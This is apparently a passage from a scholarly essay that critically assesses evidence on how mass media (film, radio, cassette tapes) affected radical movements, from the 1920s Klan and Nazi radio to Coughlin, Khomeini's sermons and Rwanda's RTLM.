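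Ang first compared counties before and after the film arrived. In the month after its arrival, lynchings and race riots were each about four times as likely as usual. But both were so rare that only 15 of the counties had either in the year after the film came. By the standard test, if the film had no effect, a lynching estimate this large would appear about 6 percent of the time, and a riot estimate this large 30 percent of the time. When Ang reassigned the arrival dates at random 500 times, two of the shuffles gave a larger jump in lynchings, and about 7 percent gave a larger jump in riots. The film probably set off some lynchings, but the result for riots is too weak to rely on.

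To study the Klan's later growth, Ang used whether a county already had a theatre in 1914 as an instrumental variable, much as Rubin used distance from Mainz. Ang estimated that a screening made a county 66 percentage points more likely to have a Klan chapter by 1930. The raw gap was about half as large: 56 percent of the counties that showed the film had chapters, compared with 25 percent of the rest. The estimates imply that the film brought the Klan about a million members, or roughly one for every six native-born white men who saw it.

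Theatres tend to be in busy towns, where a Klan organiser would also want to go. Ang controlled for population, wealth and distance from large cities, and ran two further checks. In Kansas, counties with early theatres were no more likely than others to get a chapter. Elsewhere, theatres that opened after 1918, too late for most of the tour, did not predict chapters either. These checks are reassuring, although a modest relationship could easily go undetected among Kansas's 105 counties. The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. In counties with low church membership, the estimate is 101 percentage points, but a probability cannot rise by more than 100. *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"* (Kaestner, 2023) examines the validity of Ang's claims about violence, Klan chapters and present-day hate groups.

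Ang found no effect on how counties voted. In *Reconciliation Narratives*, Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023) studied the same screenings and found that local newspapers adopted more patriotic and less divisive language, and that more men enlisted in the army. The film presented white Northerners and Southerners as natural allies. This portrayal may have helped the new Klan recruit as easily in Indiana as in Georgia.

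### Recruiters on commission

William Simmons, a former Methodist preacher, founded the second Klan on a mountain outside Atlanta on Thanksgiving Day 1915. The film was due to open in the city the following week, and he placed recruiting advertisements beside its showtimes. His men burned a cross and wore white robes, both of which came from the film and its source novel rather than the original Klan. Simmons could use the most popular film in the country as free publicity, but he gained very little from it for more than four years. The best surviving records list five chapters before the end of 1919.

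In June 1920 Simmons handed recruitment to two professional publicists, who set up a Propagation Department and sent paid organisers across the country. Each new member paid a $10 fee, of which the organiser who signed him up, known as a Kleagle, usually kept $4. The organiser's managers divided the rest with headquarters. Organisers adapted their message to each district, attacking Catholics in one place and bootleggers or immigrants in another. By 1924 the Klan had about four million members.

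Fryer and Levitt described this as a "wildly successful pyramid scheme" in *Hatred and Profits* (2007), and as multilevel marketing in the 2012 version. They combined Klan records with census data and found that in some cities members were better educated than the average American and more likely to have professional jobs. The Klan seems to have had little effect on vote totals or on where Black and foreign-born people chose to live. The 2007 version adds that politicians with Klan support had little discernible effect on legislation. Quartz's *The KKK was once a giant pyramid scheme exploiting racism* puts the Indiana leader's income at about $200,000 a year, when the average American earned less than $700.

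Fryer and Levitt conclude that the 1920s Klan is better understood as a social club than as a terrorist organisation. That goes a little far, because Klansmen flogged and tarred scores of people in the South, and the historian Kenneth Jackson attributes at least six murders to them between 1920 and 1925. But a small fraction of the four million members could have carried out that violence, and most of the others were probably paying for company, ritual and a sense of importance.

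Hostile publicity also helped the Klan's recruiters. In September 1921 the *New York World* ran a long exposé, which papers around the country reprinted, and Congress held hearings that October. Membership grew faster afterwards, and Simmons later gave Congress much of the credit.

The sales system also made the Klan fragile. Organisers earned their commission when a man joined and had little reason to keep him. Once they had signed up most of the willing men in a town, fee income fell and the leaders fought over what was left. In 1924 Congress cut immigration sharply, which removed one of the main issues the Klan campaigned on. A year later an Indiana jury convicted D. C. Stephenson, the state's former Klan leader, of murdering a young woman he had abducted and raped. The case was ruinous for a movement that advertised itself as the protector of white womanhood. By 1930 national membership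 had fallen to about 30,000. Some local groups survived, and decades later former Klansmen were among the founders of white supremacist computer networks.

### Audiences without recruiters

The Klan's first five years come close to a test of the film's effect without recruiters. Millions of people watched a film that showed Klansmen as heroes, and Simmons advertised the Klan alongside it, but almost nobody joined. The comparison with the period after recruiters set out is imperfect, because race riots, mass strikes and a panic about communism in the preceding months probably also made men readier to join. Ang's estimate does not settle whether the film could draw members by itself, because organisers worked all over the country after 1920. It measures what the film added to their efforts, and a film that halved the work of recruiting would produce the same result as one that converted people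 by itself.

Klan organisers could recruit without the film. Going by Ang's figures, nearly two-thirds of the counties that ever had a Klan chapter had no recorded screening, though some of their residents must have travelled to see it. Klan membership rates in Kansas were 50 to 100 percent higher than in neighbouring Nebraska and Missouri, where the film had toured.

In *Print Culture and the Formation of the Anarchist Movement in Spain, 1890-1915*, Yeoman (2016) argues that small local papers were central to the anarchist movement's survival and growth after its collapse in the early 1890s. The National Confederation of Labour (CNT), a union that anarchists helped to found in 1910–11, had between 15,000 and 30,000 members in its first years. After it reorganised in 1917–18, it represented hundreds of thousands of workers. Many of them wanted higher wages and a union willing to strike, and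 nobody knows how many had read an anarchist newspaper.

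## Radio in Germany and the United States, 1920–1945

The state controlled broadcasting in Germany, so a small radical group could not open its own radio station there, although anarchists could print their own newspapers. In the United States, private owners ran the stations, and many would sell an hour of airtime to anyone who could pay. By the mid-1930s, a politician or preacher in either country could talk to millions of people in their homes, and many observers thought this gave him a new kind of power over them.

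In August 1933 Hitler's propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, told visitors to a radio exhibition in Berlin that the Nazis could not have taken power or used it as they had without radio. In America, a group of educators and social scientists founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis in 1937 to help the public recognise propaganda. It sent schools a list of seven common tricks, such as name-calling and urging people to join the "bandwagon". Its book *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (1939) took its examples from the speeches of Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest with an enormous radio audience. The Institute supposed that a few lessons could teach listeners to resist, so it was less alarmed than Goebbels's claim would have justified.

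### The Martian panic

On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, much of it presented as news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. Newspapers reported the next day that terrified listeners across the country had fled their homes. In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that at least six million people had listened and that the play had frightened or disturbed at least a million of them. Campbell (2010), a historian of journalism, argues that no data support the familiar claim that the play fooled over a million people.

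The best evidence from the night of the broadcast is a C. E. Hooper ratings survey, described in WNYC's *75 Years Ago, 'War Of The Worlds' Started A Panic. Or Did It?* Hooper's staff telephoned 5,000 households and asked what they were listening to. Two percent, or about 100 households, named the play, and none said they were hearing a news broadcast. If 28 percent of listeners took the play for news, as Cantril calculated, some of those 100 households should have said they were hearing news. Cantril relied heavily on a poll taken about six weeks later, by which time people had read a great deal about a panic and may have remembered their own evening differently.

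The media historians Pooley and Socolow (2018) estimate in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* that fewer than 50 Americans were scared enough to run outside. Anxious phone calls from relatives, rather than the play, may have alarmed some of them. This figure does not by itself refute Cantril's, because many more people could have been uneasy for a few minutes and stayed in their chairs. But millions heard the play and almost nobody acted on it. According to Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated War of the Worlds panic*, the press might have told the story differently because newspapers feared radio's growing power.

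### German radio before and after January 1933

In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compiled a list of politicians' appearances on German radio from 1923 to March 1933. There were few before 1929. A 1926 regulation had banned political programmes, and the nine regional companies mostly broadcast concerts, plays, lectures and weather reports. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties forced a referendum against paying reparations for the First World War. The government campaigned against the proposal on the radio, and pro-government political programmes continued afterwards.

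The Nazis had almost no part in German election broadcasts from 1930 to 1932. Before the election of September 1930, every major party got airtime except the Nazis and the Communists. In the presidential election of 1932, only the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, could speak on the radio, and he used it to warn against Hitler. Before the parliamentary election of July 1932, Nazis made three radio appearances and government representatives made 16. Nazis made none before the election that November.

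The Nazi Party grew from 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928 to 37.3 percent in July 1932 while its opponents controlled radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 through negotiations among conservative politicians, and only then did the Nazis get the use of radio, so Goebbels's boast had the order of events wrong. Hitler's predecessors had made this easier by bringing the regional broadcasting companies under the Interior Ministry a few months earlier. Hitler gave 16 radio speeches in the five weeks before the March election. Nazi officials appeared 28 times in all, compared with four times in the previous ten years, and the only other party on the air was the Nazis' coalition partner.

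### Votes with and without radio

To estimate radio's effect on the Nazi vote, Adena and colleagues predicted signal strength in each of 958 districts, using the same terrain software that Wang later used for Coughlin. Much of Germany is flat, so hills alone produced too little variation in signal strength, and the comparison also depends on each district's distance from a transmitter. Because transmitters stood in or near big cities, where people voted differently regardless of radio, the researchers controlled for population, distance from large cities, religion, occupation, unemployment and votes cast in 1924, and compared districts within the same electoral region.

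They then used subscription records to estimate how many more households had a radio where the signal was stronger. Listeners had to pay a monthly fee of two marks, about the price of a newspaper subscription. Finally, they compared how the Nazi vote changed between elections in districts with more and fewer predicted subscribers. Where the share of households subscribing was 8.2 percentage points higher, the Nazis gained 1.8 points less between 1928 and 1930. Between November 1932 and March 1933, after the change of control, the same difference in subscriptions was associated with a gain about one point larger.

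To estimate the Nazi vote without any radio, the researchers multiplied the effect of one percentage point of subscribers by the average predicted subscription rate. In September 1930 that was 0.217 × 18.76, or 4.1 points, so without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote instead of 18.2. In March 1933 it was 0.128 × 22.83, or 2.9 points, so they would have won 41.0 percent instead of 43.9.

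The reversal between the two elections is the best reason to believe the direction of the estimates. Even when the researchers used signal strength from a single year for both elections, a stronger signal was associated with smaller Nazi gains in 1930 and larger ones in 1933. Lasting differences between places near and far from transmitters would not usually produce such a reversal. Signal strength was also unrelated to the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. The remaining rival explanation is that districts where the Nazis had done badly in 1930 for some other reason had more voters left to win over once Hitler was chancellor.

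The size of radio's effects is less certain than their direction. Every German district had some radio subscribers, so the researchers could not observe how people voted without radio. They also had to guess how many voters listened to each set. Assuming four, they calculated that 36.8 percent of listeners whom the 1930 broadcasts could have moved turned away from extremist parties, and that 9.8 percent of those reached in 1933 moved to the Nazis. Dissuading people from voting for a party is easier than persuading them to vote for one, because they can comply by staying at home.

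Losing 2.9 points in March 1933 could have cost Hitler his majority. His coalition partner, the German National People's Party, won 8 percent, so together they would have fallen just short of half the vote unless that party had picked up some of the lost votes. Losing the majority probably would not have saved the republic. The police had already arrested Communist leaders, an emergency decree had suspended most civil liberties, and the Catholic Centre Party soon voted to let Hitler's government make laws without parliament.

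### Joining the party and denouncing Jews

Radio's effect on recruitment also depended on who ran it. In 613 districts with usable membership records, Adena and colleagues found no significant relation between the strength of the radio signal and the number of people who joined the Nazi Party in 1932. Between February and May 1933, more people joined where the signal was stronger, and the estimates imply that broadcasts brought in 58 percent of the new members. The party was then in government, and membership could protect a person's job. So many people applied that the party stopped accepting members in May. The broadcasts may have persuaded listeners that Hitler would stay in power, rather than that they should agree with him.

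Personal ties also affected who joined the Nazi Party. In *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026) digitised nearly all of the party's membership records and found that early membership within a community, workplace or family had lasting effects on who joined later.

Elections no longer measured public opinion during the dictatorship, so Adena and colleagues used antisemitic acts instead. They counted letters that residents of each city sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and deportations of Jews before 1942, which often followed denunciations by neighbours. A radio signal one standard deviation stronger in 1937 was associated with 21 percent more deportations and 22 percent more letters. It had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which the party organised.

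Listeners in different cities reacted to radio in opposite ways. In cities whose inhabitants had massacred Jews during the Black Death in the fourteenth century, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities that had a Jewish community at the time but no massacre, a stronger signal was associated with 28 percent fewer deportations and 45 percent fewer letters. The researchers suggest that listeners there knew the propaganda was false and thought worse of the regime for broadcasting it.

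A massacre six centuries earlier is an indirect measure of what people believed in 1937, but the effects were also stronger where extreme nationalists had done well in 1924. Radio reduced persecution in some places, so at least some listeners must have been reacting to what the broadcasts said. If radio had worked only by letting antisemites know that nobody would punish them, it should not have reduced persecution anywhere.

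### Hitler's speeches and the Hamburg marches

Goebbels's deputy, Eugen Hadamovsky, wrote that Hitler had to hold mass rallies because he could not use the radio. Between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and March 1933, Hitler made 455 public appearances before a total audience of at least 4.5 million, though some people were surely counted more than once. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) tested whether the appearances won votes.

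Hitler's staff sent him to populous places within reach of an airfield, where extra votes were likely to win seats. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated each county's chance of a visit, matched visited counties with similar unvisited ones, and compared how their votes changed. They counted everywhere within ten kilometres of a speech as visited and excluded places ten to twenty kilometres away, in case people there had travelled to hear him. Most estimated effects were no more than one percent of eligible voters, whether positive or negative, and hardly any were statistically significant.

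The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. Hindenburg limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign in person. Hitler chartered an aeroplane, flew to 21 speeches, and gained votes where he spoke. He still lost, with 36.7 percent of the vote to Hindenburg's 53 percent.

Selb and Munzert measured what a visit by Hitler added to everything else the Nazis were doing, and their comparison would miss any effect that a speech had on the whole country. They also lacked good enough data to test whether speeches raised money or brought in members immediately afterwards. Their result is strong evidence that Hitler's visits did not win large numbers of votes in the places where he spoke, but weaker evidence about the effect of his oratory as a whole.

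Nazi marches in Hamburg seem to have had a larger effect. On 17 and 20 April 1932, about 13,000 people marched through the city, many of them brought in from elsewhere. *Going Viral* (Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues, 2025) traced the routes from police files and used the city's address book to find which of 400,000 households lived within 200 metres of them. It then compared votes at 622 polling stations before and after the marches. Where every household lived that close, the Nazi vote share rose about one percentage point more than where none did (margin of error 0.5 to 1.6 points). The party's average gain across the city was 5.6 points.

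The marches raised the Nazi vote in neighbourhoods where the party already had more than about 29 percent, many of them lower-middle-class, but the estimated effect was negative below that level. The effect also seems to have spread through personal contact. The researchers used the dates of deaths in the 1918 influenza epidemic to infer which neighbourhoods had contact with each other, since people who met often would have infected each other at about the same time. Neighbourhoods with strong ties to those on the route moved towards the Nazis too, and by November such ties accounted for about half of the total effect. Deaths in 1918 are only a rough guide to who talked to whom in 1932, so the one-point effect along the route is the safer finding.

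The results of the two studies are closer than Caprettini and colleagues suggest when they contrast their work with Selb and Munzert's. A Hamburg polling station had about 1,300 voters, whereas an average county had about 41,000. A gain of one point among people living within 200 metres of a march would be too small to detect in a county's total. Neither study explains much of the rise in the Nazi vote from 2.6 to 37.3 percent.

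### Father Coughlin against Roosevelt

Coughlin, a parish priest near Detroit, began broadcasting in 1926. After CBS dropped him in 1931, he built his own network by buying time from individual stations. Wang puts Coughlin's audience in the 1930s at 30 million a week, when the country had fewer than 130 million people. Coughlin at first supported President Franklin Roosevelt, with the slogan "Roosevelt or ruin". Wang classified every mention of Roosevelt in Coughlin's surviving scripts and found that in 1933 two-thirds were favourable and none hostile. In 1936, when Coughlin was accusing Roosevelt of serving bankers and communists, nearly 80 percent were hostile and none favourable.

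Wang compared 1,978 counties outside the South, using the signal-strength method described earlier. Where Coughlin's signal was one standard deviation stronger, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was 2.4 points lower. The difference was 2.1 points in the strictest comparison of neighbouring counties, and Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives lost about as much. Roosevelt nevertheless carried 46 of the 48 states.

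To convert the 2.4 points into a persuasion rate, Wang first estimated the change in listening. In an April 1938 Gallup poll, people in states with a signal one standard deviation stronger were 12.1 points more likely to say that they had listened to Coughlin regularly before the 1936 election. Wang also estimated that 70.7 percent would have voted for Roosevelt if Coughlin had never broadcast. Dividing 0.024 by 0.121 and then by 0.707 gives a persuasion rate of 0.281, which means that about 28 of every 100 listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt did not.

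The standard error is about nine points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 46 percent. The listening figure is the weak point, because people were recalling their habits from 18 months before and the poll recorded only which state they lived in. The 70.7 percent is also hard to believe. Roosevelt won 58.4 percent in these counties, so it implies that Coughlin cost him more than 12 points. About 30 percent of people in the poll said they had been regular listeners, and if 28 percent of the Roosevelt supporters among them had changed their minds, he would have lost only about six points. Replacing 70.7 with 65 would raise the persuasion rate only to about 30 percent, so the doubtful figure affects the total number of votes lost much more than the rate.

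### The Union Party and the German-American Bund

In 1936 Coughlin, who wanted Roosevelt to lose, helped create the Union Party, which nominated William Lemke, a North Dakota congressman. Coughlin promised to leave the air if he could not deliver nine million votes. Lemke won fewer than 900,000, just under 2 percent of the total, or about one vote for every 34 of Coughlin's weekly listeners. The shortfall of eight million votes was too large to be explained by the party's absence from the ballot in some states.

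Wang estimates that in counties with an average proportion of Catholics, a stronger signal for Coughlin's broadcasts raised the Republican Alf Landon's vote share by 2.0 points and Lemke's by 0.2, too little to distinguish from zero. The broadcasts helped Lemke more in heavily Catholic counties. Most listeners whom Coughlin turned against Roosevelt seem to have voted for the other major party rather than the radical alternative he offered.

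By the end of 1938 Coughlin was openly attacking Jews and defending Nazi Germany. The German-American Bund, an organisation of American supporters of Hitler, many of them German immigrants, was then opening branches. In Wang's main estimate, a signal one standard deviation stronger in 1939 made a city about nine percentage points more likely to have a branch in 1940. In further checks on about 740 cities with more than 10,000 people, the estimate was between 10.5 and 11.7 points, a large difference given that only 5.8 percent of those cities had a branch. Signal strength did not predict where the Bund's predecessor, the Friends of New Germany, had branches in 1934, so Coughlin was probably not just broadcasting to cities that already had organised Nazis.

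A Bund branch could be a few dozen people in a rented hall. The group probably never had more than about 25,000 paying members, or one for every 1,200 of Coughlin's weekly listeners in the mid-1930s. Its leader, Fritz Kuhn, went to prison in 1939 for stealing its money, and it dissolved after the United States entered the war. Coughlin inspired the Christian Front, whose members beat up Jews in New York and Boston. In January 1940 the FBI arrested 17 men in New York connected with the Front and accused them of plotting to overthrow the government, but the trial ended without any convictions.

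Coughlin depended on private station owners to keep selling him airtime. In 1939 the broadcasters' association adopted a code that restricted the sale of airtime for controversial opinions, and by the end of 1940 he had lost his network. He continued to publish his newspaper until 1942, when the government barred it from the mail and his archbishop ordered him to stop. His influence on voters seems to have outlasted his broadcasts. Wang found that counties with a stronger signal in 1936 still gave Democrats a smaller share of the vote after he had left the air, and that places more exposed to his broadcasts bought fewer war bonds.

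### Lazarsfeld's voters in Ohio

Paul Lazarsfeld, an Austrian psychologist of Jewish descent who settled in America in the 1930s, wanted to know whether a campaign could manipulate the public in the way Hitler's propaganda seemed to. During the 1940 presidential election, he and his colleagues interviewed a panel of about 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, roughly once a month from May to November. This let them see who changed their minds and ask why. *The People's Choice* (1944) reported that only about 8 percent had switched from one party to the other. The campaign mostly reinforced choices people had already made, or reminded waverers which side they usually took.

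Members of the panel also talked about politics more than they read about it or heard about it on the radio. Lazarsfeld's team proposed that ideas often travel from radio and newspapers to a few interested people, whom they called opinion leaders, and from them to friends and relatives. Later studies of American elections gave similar results and led to the "minimal effects" view of 1960.

Textbooks later presented Cantril's book on the Martian panic as an example of a naive belief in all-powerful media, which Lazarsfeld's surveys then corrected. Pooley and Socolow (2013), in *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, used the Rockefeller Foundation's archives to show that the two men had been working on the same project. The foundation paid for the Princeton Radio Research Project, which Lazarsfeld directed, and he and his colleague Herta Herzog did much of the work on the Martian study. He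 and Cantril then quarrelled over credit. By late 1939 they had apparently settled the dispute, with Cantril keeping the book and Lazarsfeld taking the project to Columbia University. The book's account of media influence is much subtler than its reputation suggests.

Lazarsfeld's evidence was good for the question he could study in Ohio, but Roosevelt and his Republican opponent, Wendell Willkie, were both on the radio in 1940 and could answer each other. Selb and Munzert point out that such an election is among the least likely to show a strong effect, because the two campaigns tend to cancel out. A panel in Erie County could not have shown how voters would respond if they heard only one side on the radio, as Germans did in the five weeks before the March 1933 election.

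## Cassettes in Iran and hate radio in Rwanda, 1970–1994

People who argue that a medium can carry a radical movement to victory are likely to cite two cases from the late twentieth century. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric in exile, sent recorded sermons into Iran before the revolution of 1978–79 made him the country's ruler. In Rwanda, a private radio station, RTLM, urged listeners on during the 1994 genocide.

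In both cases outsiders worried too little beforehand. CIA analysts wrote in August 1978 that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even "prerevolutionary" situation, according to Open Briefing. A month later the Defense Intelligence Agency expected the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, to stay in power for ten more years. The sociologist Charles Kurzman cites a top-secret CIA analysis that reached much the same conclusion in October, 100 days before the Shah fell. Takeyh quotes the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, admitting that the agency had not foreseen that a 78-year-old cleric would unite the Shah's opponents.

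The CIA then commissioned a study of its own mistakes, *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979), which found that no paper written between mid-1977 and November 1978 had focused on whether the regime could fall. Analysts assumed that the Shah's opponents would fall out with one another and that he would crack down if the unrest got bad enough. They knew something about elite views but very little about how strongly other Iranians felt. Some diplomats did better. *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* (Byrne, 2019) describes an embassy telegram that named Khomeini as the movement's symbolic leader, but notes that much reporting of this kind went to Washington in low-priority forms that senior officials seldom saw.

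Rwanda's information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, a member of an opposition party, told the directors of the radio station RTLM in late 1993 and again in February 1994 to stop stirring up ethnic hatred. Soldiers killed him when the genocide began. On 5 May, a month into the killing, a senior Pentagon official advised the White House against jamming the station, saying it would be expensive and ineffective.

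### From Najaf and Paris to the bazaar

The Shah exiled Khomeini in 1964, and from 1965 he lived in Najaf, a Shia shrine city in Iraq that thousands of Iranian pilgrims visited every year. According to Vakili-Zad's *Organization, Leadership and Revolution*, pilgrims smuggled Khomeini's recordings home, where a network of religious activists called the Islamic Coalition Councils copied and distributed them. A cassette fitted in a pocket. Anyone with two tape recorders could copy one, so the police could seize tapes but had no press to raid.

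In October 1978 Iraq expelled Khomeini at the Shah's request, and he moved to Neauphle-le-Château, a village near Paris. France had direct-dial telephone lines to Iran, and his aides played new recordings over the phone to a supporter there, who taped them for others to copy. Iran Prism's *The Tape Network*, an article on an anonymous website, attributes this account to Khomeini's aide Mohsen Sazegara and cites the historian Arash Azizi's estimate that a speech could be in mass circulation within nine hours. Time reported that couriers also secretly shipped tapes made on machines in France, and that these made up most of the tapes on sale.

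By then the tapes were sold openly. Vendors in Tehran shouted "Khomeini tapes here!" and small bazaar shops in cities and villages also sold them, for about $1.25 each. A distributor with the newest tape could clear $50 a day.

Nobody has a reliable total for the sermon cassettes. The most often repeated figure is attributed to Parviz Sabeti, a senior official in SAVAK, the Shah's secret police. He reportedly estimated that Iranians bought more than 100,000 sermon cassettes in 1978 and that millions had heard one. Iran Prism gives both claims, but its footnote cites only unnamed SAVAK records and later interviews. Other numbers on the site are implausible. It says a tape cost $2.85 to make and sold for $1.25, which would have meant a loss on every sale. The Sabeti figure is at best a well-placed official's guess, and nobody has produced his evidence for it.

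A figure of 100,000 tapes sold is at least believable. To make $50 a day at $1.25 a tape, a distributor had to sell at least 40 a day, so ten such distributors could have sold 100,000 in 250 days. The true number could be much higher, especially since sales leave out copies that people made for friends. Iran had about 36 million people, so 100,000 tapes would be one for every 360. If 20 people listened to each tape, the audience would have been two million.

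### Trusted voices and reluctant mosques

Annabelle Sreberny-Mohammadi and Ali Mohammadi, two communication scholars who had been in Iran during the revolution, made the best-known case that the tapes mattered in *Small Media, Big Revolution* (1994). By "small media" they meant cassettes and photocopied leaflets, as opposed to the Shah's radio and television. State broadcasting reached far more people, but many of them did not believe it. Cassettes let people hear Khomeini's own voice at home, which mattered in a country where more than half of adults could not read.

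The Mohammadis did not claim that the technology would have worked by itself. Khomeini's recordings passed through mosques, bazaars and families that people already trusted, and they used religious language that almost every Iranian understood. Secular opponents of the Shah could copy tapes and leaflets just as easily, but they had no comparable places to distribute and discuss them.

This explanation depends on the mosques being available, and Kurzman doubts that they were. In *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004), he argues that the revolutionaries took over the mosque network during the revolution. According to Yee's (2010) review of the book, they publicly invited reformist clerics to join the movement from late 1977, which made refusal embarrassing, and the reformists reluctantly cooperated or stood aside. Until then, according to Times Higher Education's *The improbable revolt*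 (2004), "quietist" clergy, who kept out of politics and were suspicious of revolution, controlled most mosques. Many of the mosques that played Khomeini's tapes in the autumn of 1978 would presumably have refused them a few years earlier.

Vakili-Zad holds the opposite view. He thinks the riots of June 1963, which followed Khomeini's arrest, failed because the clergy had no national organisation, and that Khomeini spent the next 15 years building one. The Coalition Councils date from 1963, and in October 1964 they got 500 young people to distribute 40,000 leaflets in Tehran. Vakili-Zad also counts about 80,000 mosques and 200,000 clerics among the resources Khomeini could draw on.

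Those totals measure what existed, not how many mosques or clerics would obey Khomeini. Vakili-Zad admits that reliable information about the underground is scarce, so he relies on religious scholars and participants' own accounts. Having just won a revolution, the participants had good reason to exaggerate how much of it they had planned. Kurzman's account seems stronger for the mosques as a whole, but Vakili-Zad is probably right that a small, committed organisation was copying tapes and leaflets long before 1977.

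Kurzman also argues that many supposed causes of the revolution were its effects. The cassette boom may be one of them. The protests began in January 1978, after the newspaper *Ettela'at* printed an insulting article about Khomeini and security forces shot demonstrators in Qom, the centre of religious learning. Mourners gathered 40 days after each set of deaths, as Shia custom prescribes, and new clashes killed more people. Street vendors could sell Khomeini's cassettes openly only after the state had begun to lose control of the streets, and by then many people wanted them because of the protests.

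### How small was Khomeini's following?

In 1977 Khomeini's allies in Tehran listed the clerics who would support, without reservation, his claim to rule in God's name. *The Spirit of Allah* (Taheri 1985) reports that the list had no more than 75 names. Taheri puts the number of clerics and seminary students in Iran at about 85,000, fewer than half of Vakili-Zad's 200,000, and says about 1,200 of them held senior rank. Even if everyone on the list was senior, Khomeini could count on about 6 percent of the leading clergy. The activists beneath them worked in cells of up to twelve people. Taheri's numbers deserve some caution because he had edited a Tehran daily under the Shah and relies heavily on private conversations, but they agree with Kurzman's picture of a reluctant clergy.

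That makes Khomeini's organisation a small radical group, though Khomeini himself was well known. Taheri places him among the country's top dozen ayatollahs by 1958, and his arrest in June 1963 set off two days of riots in which troops killed hundreds of people. Like Luther, he had standing that most fringe leaders lack, and most of his tapes went to people who already respected clerics.

Respect for Khomeini also did not mean agreement with his programme. In the excerpts that Time printed, he attacks American influence, dancing and mixed schools, and tells the clergy, the shopkeepers and the universities to unite. He says religious leaders would have governed better, but he does not explain his doctrine that a senior cleric should hold supreme power. According to Kurzman, more than a tenth of the population marched against the Shah on 10 and 11 December 1978. The marchers included liberals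 and Marxists who had never wanted the government that followed.

### Other channels

Iranians also heard about Khomeini from the BBC's Persian service. Many listened on shortwave, particularly during the two months from November 1978 when a strike closed the main newspapers. The service reported demonstrations as they happened and passed on what Khomeini was saying. The Shah's ambassador in London complained about it repeatedly. Many Iranians took its reports as a sign that Britain had abandoned the Shah, and supporters of the monarchy have blamed the BBC ever since.

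Kurzman thinks people joined the protests when they came to believe that enough others would. If he is right, the BBC may have mattered as much as the tapes of Khomeini's sermons, because people could learn from its news bulletins how many others were acting on what he wanted. Foreign reporters also helped. Time's *The Unknown Ayatullah Khomeini* notes that his move to France gave the world's press easy access to him for the first time, and he gave more than a hundred interviews there.

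No study has isolated the effect of the cassettes. Doing so would require records of which towns received more tapes for reasons unrelated to local politics, and nobody kept such records. The closest comparison is a protest in December 1891, when Iranians gave up tobacco almost overnight because of a religious ruling attributed to Mirza Hasan Shirazi, a senior cleric who also lived in Iraq. Telegrams and handwritten copies spread the ruling, and within weeks the Shah at the time cancelled the tobacco monopoly he had sold to a British company. A cleric living abroad could evidently mobilize Iranians without tapes, at least when the clergy and the merchants were on the same side. But cancelling a tobacco monopoly is much easier than overthrowing a monarchy, and the speed of the tapes may have mattered more in 1978, when Khomeini had to respond to events in Tehran every few days.

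### Cassette sermons in Egypt

Egyptians listened to at least as many taped sermons as Iranians did. Abd al-Hamid Kishk, a blind preacher who criticised the government, became famous across the Arab world in the 1970s through his cassettes. The anthropologist Charles Hirschkind spent much of the mid-1990s in Cairo with people who played such tapes in taxis, shops and kitchens, and described them in *The Ethical Soundscape* (2006). Most wanted to become better Muslims, so they used the sermons to train their emotions and habits, and argued with one another about what they had heard. Officials and foreign journalists tended to associate the tapes with militancy, but militants were a small minority of the audience. Members of one armed group assassinated President Anwar Sadat in 1981, and an insurgency in the 1990s killed more than a thousand people, but neither attracted a mass following. Egypt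 differed from Iran in many ways, including the state's greater control over leading religious institutions, so the comparison cannot show exactly why Egypt had no Islamic revolution. But histories of the medium that cover only Iran suffer from selection bias, because they omit a country where taped sermons were widespread for 20 years without a revolution.

### Who owned RTLM

Rwanda's Hutu majority had dominated the government since independence in 1962. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mostly of exiles from the Tutsi minority, invaded from Uganda. President Juvénal Habyarimana came under pressure to negotiate with the rebels and share power with Hutu opposition parties.

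Hutu extremists had used the state station, Radio Rwanda. In March 1992 it repeatedly broadcast a false report that Tutsi were planning to murder leading Hutu, and crowds then killed Tutsi in the Bugesera region. Opposition politicians had Ferdinand Nahimana, the historian who ran the state information office, removed. He helped found a private company, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines, which went on air in July 1993.

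RTLM was nominally private, but its shareholders included the president, ministers, army officers and bankers. Its chairman, Félicien Kabuga, was one of the richest men in the country and related to the president's family by marriage. Another founder, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, was a leader of a small extremist party that opposed any compromise with the RPF. The station played Congolese dance music, and its presenters joked, gossiped and took calls, which made the state station sound stiff by comparison. Between songs, they described Tutsi as accomplices of the rebels.

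On 6 April 1994 the president's plane was shot down. Extremist officers and politicians murdered the moderate leaders, formed a government and set about killing the Tutsi. RTLM's presenters called on listeners to guard roadblocks and hunt down "cockroaches", and sometimes named people or said where they were hiding. In about a hundred days soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least half a million people, nearly all of them Tutsi. The extremists had been a faction of the ruling elite even before April, so RTLM resembles German radio after January 1933 more than Khomeini's tapes.

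### One participant in ten

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott measured the station's effect in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014). Rwanda's hills let him apply the signal-strength method used in the studies of German and American radio to just over a thousand villages. For each village, he measured violence by the number of people prosecuted in the gacaca courts, the community courts that Rwanda set up after the genocide to try suspects where they had lived. He counted those accused of organised violence, mostly militia members and their leaders, separately from other civilians.

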